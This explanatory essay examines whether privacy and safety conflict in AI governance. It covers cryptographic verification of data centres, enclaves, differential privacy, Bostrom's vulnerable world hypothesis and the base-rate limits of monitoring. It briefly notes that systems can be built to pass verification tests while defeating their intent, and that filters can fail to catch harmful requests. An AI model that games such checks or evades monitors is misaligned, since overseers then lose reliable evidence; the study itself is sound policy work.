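# Privacy and Safety in the Governance of Powerful AI: Complementary or in Tension?

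## What privacy, safety and verifiable oversight mean

The governance of powerful AI consists of the laws, treaties and company practices that limit what people may build and run, and the ways of checking whether people comply. Checking usually involves looking at information someone wants to keep private, such as users' conversations, a company's designs or a government's military plans. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this means privacy and safety conflict, or whether good engineering and institutions can provide both.

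In this debate, privacy means control over who learns what about a person, company or state. Safety means protection from serious harm caused by people who misuse AI, by AI systems that act against human intent, or by those who control the systems. Oversight is any arrangement in which one party checks how another develops or uses AI and can act on what it finds.

### One fact and everything around it

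Suppose a law lets companies run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests. A company declares that its data centre, which has 10,000 AI chips, runs only approved models. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) uses a similar declaration as an example. The regulator wants to know only whether the declaration is true.

Inspectors could find out by reading the logs and comparing the running software with the approved versions. But the logs contain what users typed, including medical questions and unpublished work. Comparing the software means handling the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many verification methods need substantial access to data centres. It recommends building AI data centres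 apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less. Inspectors would also remember what they saw. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that all sides can examine a piece of code to confirm that it passes on only what the job requires, but they can't check a human inspector this way.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "bundling problem" for the difficulty of sharing one piece of information without revealing others. A barman checking that a customer is old enough to drink has to look at a driver's licence, which also shows the customer's name, address and height. The date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. The paper's general answer is structured transparency, which means designing a flow of information so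 that it reveals what an agreed purpose needs and nothing more.

The prover, here the company, is the party that shows it follows a rule, and the verifier, here the regulator, is the party that checks. Either may cheat. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* plans for the worst case, in which the prover secretly uses approved models for forbidden purposes and the verifier uses the inspection to try to steal weights, code and training data.

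### Whose privacy, and which danger

"Privacy versus safety" combines several questions. Users may want to hide their conversations from the AI company or from the police. Harack describes companies as fearing that competitors will learn the ideas behind their products, and states as fearing that other states will find weaknesses in their industry or armed forces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses "confidentiality" for all of these, covering corporate secrets, state secrets and the privacy of individuals whose data is in AI datasets. The verifier can have secrets too, because a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them.

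The danger varies as well. The table crosses the two questions for ordinary secrecy, with no special technology in place.

| Whose privacy, from whom | People misuse AI | AI acts against human intent | Overseers or controllers abuse their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, from AI companies and governments | Conflict: an attacker's requests stay hidden along with everyone else's | Mixed: testers can study a model without knowing its users, but some failures appear only in real use | Aligned: officials cannot punish critics for conversations they cannot read |
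| Developers, from regulators, rivals and thieves | Mixed: secret weights are harder to steal, but regulators cannot check the safeguards | Conflict: a company can bury a worrying test result | Mixed: secrecy protects a company from a hostile government and also hides the company's own abuses |
| States, from other states | Conflict: a government can run hacking or disinformation systems unseen | Conflict: rivals cannot tell whether a dangerous project has stopped | Mixed: foreign inspectors cannot spy, but nobody abroad sees a government turn AI on its own citizens |

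Whom information is kept from matters as much as whose information it is. Keeping a model's weights from thieves reduces the risk of misuse, but keeping them from a safety regulator may increase it. Governments can also be the ones inspected. Gloria Z observes that an auditor could use the same methods to verify that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance.

### Tools for showing one thing and hiding the rest

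A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Hashes can therefore be used to make a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes data now so that someone can check it later. Suppose Ann and Ben want to toss a coin by telephone. Ann picks heads, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and reads Ben the hash. Ben calls tails. Ann then reveals her choice and the random number, and Ben recomputes the hash. If it matches, he knows she did not switch after hearing his call. Without the random number, Ben could have hashed "heads" and "tails" himself before calling and seen which matched.

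In Cankaya's design, devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic. The regulator receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the originals. Later the regulator picks some hashes at random, and the company must feed the matching originals into a sealed facility that outputs an answer in an agreed format, such as "approved model: yes". The regulator needs to check only a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the regulator checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. Sampling cannot catch work that left no record, so the regulator also needs completeness, the assurance that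 no relevant activity is missing from what it was shown.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer then combines the secret key with a text to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key but nobody can forge without the secret one. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights. If a physician signs a judgement on the worker's fitness, the employer can verify its source without calling the physician.

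A zero-knowledge proof goes further and shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to him, and Ann wants to convince him that their colours differ. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Ben is convinced but doesn't learn which ball is which colour, because Ann only told him whether he had swapped them, which he already knew. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, describes a practical use in which a person proves to a social media platform that they are at least 16 without showing anything else on their identity document. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the mathematical example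 of proving that a large public number is a valid signing key, meaning the product of two suitable primes, without disclosing the primes.

For AI models, the main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts full cryptographic proofs at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Its faster alternative uses commitments. The provider hashes the steps of a model's computation, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single one remains, which commits the provider to every step. The provider then reveals only a few randomly chosen steps. This gives statistical evidence that the right model produced the answer, which is a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

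Another limit would remain even with faster computers, because some checks depend on something outside the computation, like a physician's opinion or a laboratory test. Chiesa and colleagues proved that such checks cannot, in general, be zero knowledge. To sketch their argument, suppose a drug company claims to have a molecule that passes every test but wants to keep the molecule secret. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, make up perfect results for it, and then send exactly the messages an honest company would send. The buyer can catch the cheat only by ordering a real test, which requires knowing what the molecule is. So a protocol either lets cheats through or reveals the secret. The formal proof treats test results as random bits, so it may not apply to particular checks with more structure. One way around the limit is for the laboratory to sign each result. The company can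 then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed results that meet the standard, but the buyer must trust the laboratory, and the laboratory sees the molecule.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Take three AI companies that want to publish their total number of serious incidents, where A had 3, B had 5 and C had 2. Each company splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, dropping any hundreds, and gives one piece to each company:

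| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum, without hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 41 | 17 | 45 | 3 |
| B's number | 62 | 80 | 63 | 5 |
| C's number | 9 | 30 | 63 | 2 |
| Total each company announces | 12 | 27 | 71 | 10 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to 10, the correct total, and no company has seen another's figure. The total can still reveal some information, however. B now knows that A and C had 5 incidents between them, and if C later leaks its number, B can work out A's.

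Bluemke and colleagues call protection against this kind of inference output privacy, and the main tool for it is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. The publisher adds random noise to the answer. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and M the noisy procedure that produces the published figure. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives the condition, which must hold for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

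Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) uses ε = ln 2. Because e^ε is then 2, one person's record can at most double or halve the probability of any result. If an AI company has a 3% chance of publishing "120 users flagged" without Maria's record, the chance with her record is between 1.5% and 6%, so readers can learn very little about her from the published figure.

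Counts are easy to protect because one person changes a count by at most 1. According to NIST's *Counting Queries*, it is enough to add noise from the bell-like Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. For ε = ln 2, the typical error is about 1.4, which hardly matters in a count of 12,000 but makes a count of one useless. A regulator could learn this way that flagged requests had doubled without learning who made them. Repeated questions weaken the protection, so publishers fix a total ε in advance, called the privacy budget, and each release uses up part of it. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* explains that in the central version, one body holds everyone's true data and adds the noise, so people have to trust it. In the local version, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, which removes the need for trust but makes the results much less accurate.

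### From the key in the chip to the regulator's check

The remaining way to hide data during a computation relies on hardware. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip that keeps its contents from the machine's own operator, mainly by encrypting memory. Attestation is a signed report from the chip stating which software it is running. Simplified from Gloria Z's account, the process goes like this:

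1. At the factory, the vendor fuses a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate, signed by the vendor, that ties the chip's identity to that key. The chip's key in turn certifies a second key for signing reports.
2. When the machine starts, code in permanent memory hashes the next piece of software before handing control to it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on upwards. The chip combines these hashes into a tamper-evident record, the measurement.
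3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old report.
4. The chip puts the measurement, its firmware version and the random number into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to the vendor, checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the hashes of approved software. It also rejects firmware with known flaws.
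6. Only after a successful check does the user's device send its encrypted request, or the model's owner release the key that unlocks the weights.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a service in operation on Microsoft's Azure cloud that is close to the regulator's case. The service runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the surrounding software and the model's standing instructions. An outsider can check the policy without reading anyone's requests. However, the enclave's report covers only that enclave, and researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves of several makes.

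*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document for internet engineers, distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but the regulator must still decide whether to rely on the chip's vendor and on whoever supplied the list of approved hashes.

### Who writes the rule and who holds the keys

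That list shows the limits of verification. A regulator could prove that a data centre ran only approved models even if the approved list included a dangerous model, or excluded a harmless one because a minister disliked its maker. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly do not address which workloads a law should allow. Rules also differ in how much judgement they require. Among the sample treaty rules that Cankaya lists, "run only listed systems" can be checked by comparing hashes, whereas a ban on covert influence campaigns requires someone to decide what counts as one. Harack also warns that provers who know a test in detail can build systems that pass it but defeat its intent.

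Oversight also differs in who holds the power to check. Under central oversight, one body writes the rule, receives the evidence, decides when a human may read private material, and imposes the penalty. Distributed oversight divides these powers among parties that do not answer to each other. Cryptography does not determine whether oversight is central or distributed. Oversight is central when one agency holds every key to an advanced verification system, and it is already somewhat distributed when police need a judge's warrant to read a letter.

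Cryptography can, however, enforce the division through threshold approval, a rule that an action needs the keys of at least k out of n independent holders. The simplest version uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x, and three holders could receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) as their keys. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the secret where x is zero. One holder alone learns nothing useful, since a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that one point reveals nothing about the secret.) If the secret unlocks flagged conversations, a regulator, a court and a civil liberties group might hold one key each, so that none of them could read anything alone and the loss of one key would not block an urgent case. This protection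 depends on the holders' independence, because an office that controls two of them could use both keys without anyone else's approval.

Verifiable oversight is meant to address what Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An overseer set up to stop the misuse of information is another party that could misuse it, and one that knows even more.

### Three positions

Some researchers think privacy and safety can improve together. Harack argues that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets, and Gloria Z calls the choice between verifiability and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy". On this view, the conflicts in the table come mostly from crude methods of inspection. If provers can show the one fact that matters, and no single party can demand the rest, then users, companies and states keep more of their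 privacy than they do now, and rules become easier to enforce. This view holds only if a narrow check can establish the dangerous facts.

Others think the conflict is real and that privacy protections will hide dangerous activity. They point to private inference, where the provider running an AI model cannot read the user's requests or the answers. They argue that nobody could then notice a user planning an attack, and that a check written in advance would miss dangers its writers did not foresee. Gloria Z, who disagrees, describes people who would ban private AI products for this reason and who regretfully see the lost privacy as a "freedom tax" in exchange for safety. Their case depends on how much protection comes from humans, or other AI systems, being able to see what users do.

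Another group worries about entrenchment, in which a controlling party uses oversight powers to make its own position hard to challenge or remove. This objection applies even to verification that works perfectly and leaks nothing. A government that can confirm that every large data center runs only approved software can also refuse to approve its opponents' software, without reading a single message. For this group, the important questions are political, such as who can change the list of approved software, who can withhold a required authorization, and whether anyone can take the system away from the people who run it.

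## Theory: why protecting privacy can cost safety

The best-known argument for watching people more closely concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Technologies cannot be uninvented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than careful policy.

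His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists learned this only by doing the research.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis, premise by premise

The hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

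The semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly how the world works today, has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

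Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, by one historian's estimate, but the cult's attacks mostly went wrong and killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI far more capable than humans would give such groups the competence they have lacked. He imagines a cultist asking an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. If the cultist uses private inference, the company running the model can't read the request.

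Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. They differ in whose privacy stands in the way of a solution:

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What could prevent disaster | Whose privacy it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy (Type 1) | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | Police who stop nearly every attempt | Individuals', from their governments |
| Powerful actors gain from destruction (Type 2a) | The nuclear power that strikes first survives | Global governance with intrusive inspections | States', from foreign inspectors |
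| Many people each do a little damage (Type 2b) | Greenhouse gases warm the planet several times more than they really do | Rules that every state enforces | Usually little, because states can punish polluters afterwards |
| Nobody intends harm (Type 0) | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution and research beforehand | Little |

The argument for mass surveillance depends mainly on the case where destruction becomes easy. Bostrom finds other remedies inadequate. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic. Keeping dangerous knowledge secret fails once other people rediscover it. Threats of punishment don't deter people who accept their own destruction.

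Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of such people might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so devastation might take thousands of attackers or just one. If each order of magnitude for the number required is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the full number would have been enough and half would not.

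That leaves preventive policing, catching people while they prepare. Bostrom illustrates an intense version with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. Encrypting messages would not stop it, since the cameras would record what people type and read. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

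Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system could leave too little time. A reliable system would take years to build, but the warning could be as short as hours or days, for example if a blogger explains how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he accepts that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system for oppression.

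### What Bostrom claims and what others say he claims

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if mass destruction became easy, survival might require ubiquitous surveillance. This gives the world a reason to develop the capacity for such surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against doing so. His argument also supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly rejects, not more policing in general.

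He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people timid and conventional if they believe that everything they do is on record. As a safeguard, he suggests structured transparency, with several independent parties who must all agree before the system operates. This resembles the proposals for distributed oversight. He leaves open whether it would work in practice.

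Critics have nevertheless read the paper as a recommendation. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes Bostrom as "advocating for the urgency of extensive exceptional measures". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, calls this reading a misunderstanding, because the severity of the measures Bostrom discusses depends on the size of the threat. *Big Brother*, an article on the news site Futurism, reported that Bostrom seems to prefer constant surveillance to the end of civilization. That is closer to his view, and the article also quoted his warning about the "huge downsides" of mass surveillance.

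A reader who looked only at the paper's summary for policymakers could reasonably conclude that Bostrom wanted a worldwide surveillance system built. The summary, on the first page, says that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", without repeating the caveats. The main text also says almost nothing about the downsides until late in the paper, on the grounds that people already know them.

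### How far the objections reach

Ćirković argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance, which would radicalise still more. The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate the effect's size. Bostrom's reasoning about halving the number of attackers also applies to doubling it. If one attacker is enough to devastate the world, having twice as many makes little difference, so Ćirković's objection matters most for weapons that take many attackers to do that much damage.

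Ćirković also proposes that researchers map how technologies depend on each other, so that they can find dangerous branches and steer away from them before anyone develops them. Bostrom supports a similar approach, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A good map would reduce the need to watch everybody, but some monitoring would still be necessary, because a ban on a line of research works only if someone can tell whether laboratories are obeying it.

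Hobson and Corry object on political grounds that calling something a threat to the survival of "humanity" makes emergency powers seem legitimate, and that someone has to decide what humanity is and what endangers it. They fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in everyone's name. Their objection gives people a reason to distrust anyone who announces that weapons of mass destruction have become easy to make and asks for the powers to deal with them, but it doesn't show that this could never happen.

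Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that global surveillance would discourage free thought and eccentricity even if it worked, had well-meaning operators and was democratically approved. People who relied on it might also neglect other defences. The case for surveillance is weaker without those assumptions, since a system with many errors would do the same social harm and prevent fewer attacks. Brewer concludes, with little confidence, that the harms probably outweigh the benefits. This is an objection to building the system and does not refute the hypothesis itself.

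Another reply is that people could defend themselves in other ways, such as with cheap vaccines or protective equipment. If those worked well enough, the virus would no longer devastate civilization by default, so it would not count as a black ball. Bostrom's argument is therefore hard to refute on its own terms, but governments can learn little from it until someone shows that a particular technology meets the definition.

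### Why rare dangers expose many harmless people

Preventive policing also requires the watchers to tell a plotter from everyone else, which is hard whenever plotters are rare. Imagine an AI service with 1.2 billion users, of whom one in a million is planning a serious attack. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, but the figure here is only an assumption for the sake of arithmetic. An automatic monitor flags 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

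| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users | 1,080 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Harmless users | about 1.2 million | about 1,198.8 million | about 1,200 million |

A flagged user has a 0.09% chance of being dangerous (1,080 divided by about 1,201,080), even though the monitor sounds accurate. There are roughly 1,100 false flags for every true one. For half the flags to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless users.

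The company could have people check the flags. At ten minutes each, this would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 120 full-time employees. A large company can easily afford that. The loss of privacy is a much bigger problem, because strangers would read the conversations of 1.2 million harmless people, and the flagged conversations would often contain sensitive material, such as a novelist's plot about a poisoning or a virologist's unpublished research. If the monitor ran again every month and its errors were random, about 14 million harmless people would have a conversation read in a year.

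Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they correctly confirm 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones. They would then send the police 972 dangerous people and about 12,000 harmless ones. This list is far more accurate than the original flags, but it still has about twelve harmless people for each dangerous one, and each of those harmless people may now face an investigation.

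Replacing the human readers with a second automatic check would help only as far as that check used different evidence from the first, such as what a user has bought. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 972 dangerous users and only 1,200 harmless ones would remain. But mistakes are rarely unrelated. Both programs would flag the novelist's plot, for example, because it resembles a real one.

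People often use this arithmetic to argue against mass monitoring, but it also shows how a privacy rule can reduce safety. Suppose a law let the company's reviewers read a conversation only when its user was more likely than not to be dangerous. None of the flags meets that standard, so the law would stop reviewers from reading the conversations of 1.2 million harmless people, but also those of all 1,080 detected attackers. Whether the rule is worth having depends on what the attackers could do. Few people would accept jailing anywhere near a hundred innocent people for every fraudster, but Bostrom guesses that the public would accept a hundred for every real plotter after the destruction of a few great cities.

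### What private statistics cannot reveal

A company might try to avoid this trade-off by releasing only differentially private statistics. These can show a trend but not who is responsible for it, and the definition of differential privacy lets us calculate how well the statistics hide a dangerous person.

Suppose an investigator looks at a published result and decides whether to flag Maria. Let S be the set of results that would lead the investigator to flag her. Now compare two databases that are identical except for Maria's record, which shows dangerous activity in one and harmless activity in the other. With the dangerous record, the probability of a result in S is the detection rate. With the harmless record, it is the false-alarm rate. Differential privacy limits how far these two probabilities can differ:

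detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

The term δ (delta) is a small extra allowance in a looser version of the definition and is zero in the strict version. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the limit in this form. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that limits on false alarms and missed detections are equivalent to differential privacy, so any system that satisfies the definition is subject to those limits.

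With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so when δ is close to zero, an investigator who wrongly flags 1% of harmless people can catch at most about 2.7% of dangerous ones. In the service with 1.2 billion users, the investigator would flag 12 million harmless people and find at most about 33 of the 1,200 attackers.

Aiming for a high detection rate makes things worse. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) also states the mirror-image limit for the strict version:

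1 − false-alarm rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − detection rate)

To catch 90% of the attackers with ε = 1, the investigator would have to flag at least 73% of harmless users, which is hardly better than flagging people at random. A larger ε would allow better detection but would weaken everyone's privacy protection.

More computing power doesn't help identify Maria, because the limit applies to every possible test on the published statistic. A tip from a neighbour could help, but then the identification would come from the tip rather than the statistic. The statistic would be almost the same whatever she did, which protects her privacy but also means nobody can use it to find her.

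Differential privacy hides groups less well than individuals. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. For ten accounts working together, that limit rises to e^(10ε), or about 22,000 when ε = 1, which is too loose to rule out detection. Published statistics could therefore reveal a large coordinated campaign, although a lone attacker would stay hidden.

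Supporters of narrow disclosure reply that differential privacy is the wrong tool for finding individuals and that other tools can do this. Brewer mentions a cryptographic method for police who want to know which phones were near several crime scenes. It shows them only the phone numbers recorded at every scene and hides the rest. The method protects most people well because it does not try to protect those whose numbers match.

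*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) gives a mathematical version of this idea. Ordinary differential privacy gives everyone the same protection, which is "incompatible" with identifying targets such as terrorists. The paper's variant protects only people who are not targets. An agency starts from a known target in a network of contacts and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any further targets it finds. When this turns up no more targets, the agency ranks the remaining people by how closely they are connected to the known targets, adds random noise to the scores, and investigates from the top of the list until it finds another target. Because of the noise, someone who sees the final list of targets can learn little about any innocent person's contacts. In experiments on two large social networks, the private searches found almost as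 many targets as ordinary ones.

The method protects privacy only from outsiders who see whom the agency acts against. The agency itself has the whole network and investigates some innocent people. The method also needs a known target to start from and a practical way to investigate whether someone is a target. It would help little with a lone user of an AI service who has no suspicious contacts.

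### Questions written in advance

Narrow disclosure requires fixing a question beforehand. A company might prove that none of its users asked for help with any pathogen on an official list, and reveal nothing else. If a laboratory then publishes a new way to make a harmless virus deadly, the company can still truthfully give that proof while a user asks for help with the virus, because the list is out of date.

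Bostrom recounts how a wrong assumption led scientists to underestimate Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An inspector who had asked only about the kind of lithium they expected to contribute could have received a perfect proof and still missed the danger.

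A related problem is that filters can fail even when the danger is known. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some specially constructed models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones.

A regulator can update its questions. It can also ask new questions about old records if the company has kept them and committed to them with hashes, which make any later changes detectable. But this means storing conversations that the company might otherwise delete, which leaves more for a thief to steal or a government to demand. Somebody also has to realise that a new question is needed, and people who read raw conversations sometimes notice a danger that nobody had thought to define.

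An automatic monitor could try to do the same by flagging anything unusual, but a criterion this vague produces more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read the conversations of 12 million innocent people.

Even overseers with full access can miss a danger. The scientists behind Castle Bravo designed the bomb and could examine every part of it, but they didn't foresee that its lithium-7 would add to the explosion. Open-ended access gives overseers a better chance of noticing something unexpected, but nobody has a good estimate of how much better.

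### Where watching would matter

Protecting privacy therefore reduces safety when an individual could cause enormous harm, the warning signs appear only in private material, and no less intrusive check would work. The last condition often doesn't hold. Bostrom points out that a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need a DNA-making machine. A person designing a virus with AI might then have to order DNA from one of these companies, and checking the orders would intrude on far fewer people than reading the conversations of 1.2 billion.

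There would be no such checkpoint for a weapon made from household materials, so the case for watching people directly would be much stronger. These arguments can't establish whether AI will make such a weapon possible. They also don't establish how many attackers only monitoring would stop, since a careful attacker can switch to an unmonitored service.

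## Theory: why verifiable, distributed oversight could protect both

In a 2018 talk, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether overseers must look through private material to find out if it is dangerous, as arguments for closer surveillance usually assume. He imagines a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without equipment, the officer can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never made mistakes, the officer would learn only whether the bag contains a bomb.

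Garfinkel describes one trade-off between privacy and security and another between accountability and security, and the dog weakens both. The second arises in searches because governments often say that if they published how they choose whom to search, criminals would learn to avoid being searched. When a dog is used, the bag's owner can see it sniff the bag and hear whether it barks, so the police can't easily lie about why they opened the bag.

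Other researchers have developed similar ideas. No single author states the whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Overseers usually need a narrow fact, such as whether a bag holds a bomb, and not everything around it.
2. Machines can work out that fact, and show that they did so correctly, without anyone collecting the rest.
3. If independent parties share control of the machines and outsiders can inspect them, nobody can easily turn them to other uses.
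4. People, companies and governments that can keep their secrets will accept more oversight.
5. Privacy and safety can therefore both improve.

### How good the dog has to be

American law already treats narrow searches differently. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police may use a drug dog during a lawful traffic stop if the sniff reveals only a substance that nobody has a right to possess. *Binary Searches and the Potential for 100 Percent Enforcement* (Simmons, 2019) uses the term "binary search" for a search that reveals only whether illegal activity is present. Simmons calls these searches "positive sum surveillance" because, if designed properly, they can detect more crime without intruding more on privacy.

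Real dogs make mistakes. In his dissent in the same case, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Souter called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". Rice and Velasco, in *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds*, tested drug dogs in their normal training environments, where one would expect them to do well. The dogs correctly alerted more than 90% of the time. The false alert rates were 4% for Belgian Malinois and 11% for German Shepherds, although the difference was not statistically significant.

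Suppose a bomb dog finds 90% of bombs and wrongly barks at 4% of harmless bags, and that one bag in 10,000 contains a bomb:

| What the police do | Harmless bags opened | Chance of finding the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Open every bag | 9,999 | 100% |
| Open 500 bags at random | about 500 | 5% |
| Open the bags the dog barks at | about 400 | 90% |
| Open no bags | 0 | 0% |

Whether the dog improves both privacy and safety depends on what the police did before. If they searched bags at random, the dog improves both. If they opened every bag, it protects privacy much better but misses some bombs. If they opened none, it finds most bombs but exposes 400 innocent people.

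The dog also has to look for the right thing. After Congress legalised hemp, dogs trained to detect marijuana could alert to a legal plant, so an alert no longer meant that someone had broken the law.

### Finding a bank robber without collecting the phone records

Garfinkel's claim that analysing data need not mean collecting it is based on work about a real investigation. Two men known as the High Country Bandits robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* recounts that someone saw one of them using a mobile phone near a bank, and that the FBI then obtained lists of the phones that had connected to cell towers near three of the robberies. Of the roughly 150,000 numbers on the lists, only one appeared on all three, and it belonged to one of the robbers.

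The FBI had also collected the numbers of some 149,999 people who had merely been near a bank. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to find the robber without doing this, and Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, made it faster. Several government agencies, here three, have to run the search together:

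1. A database stores every phone number encrypted with the keys of all three agencies. This encryption includes randomness, so the same number looks different each time it appears and nobody can match the entries.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption from every entry and adds a temporary layer that has no randomness. The other agencies' layers stay on, so nobody sees a phone number.
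3. Once all three have done this, entries for the same phone look identical. The agencies compare the lists and count how many entries appear on all of them.
4. If there are too many matches, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can then read anything. Otherwise, the agencies decrypt only the matching entries.

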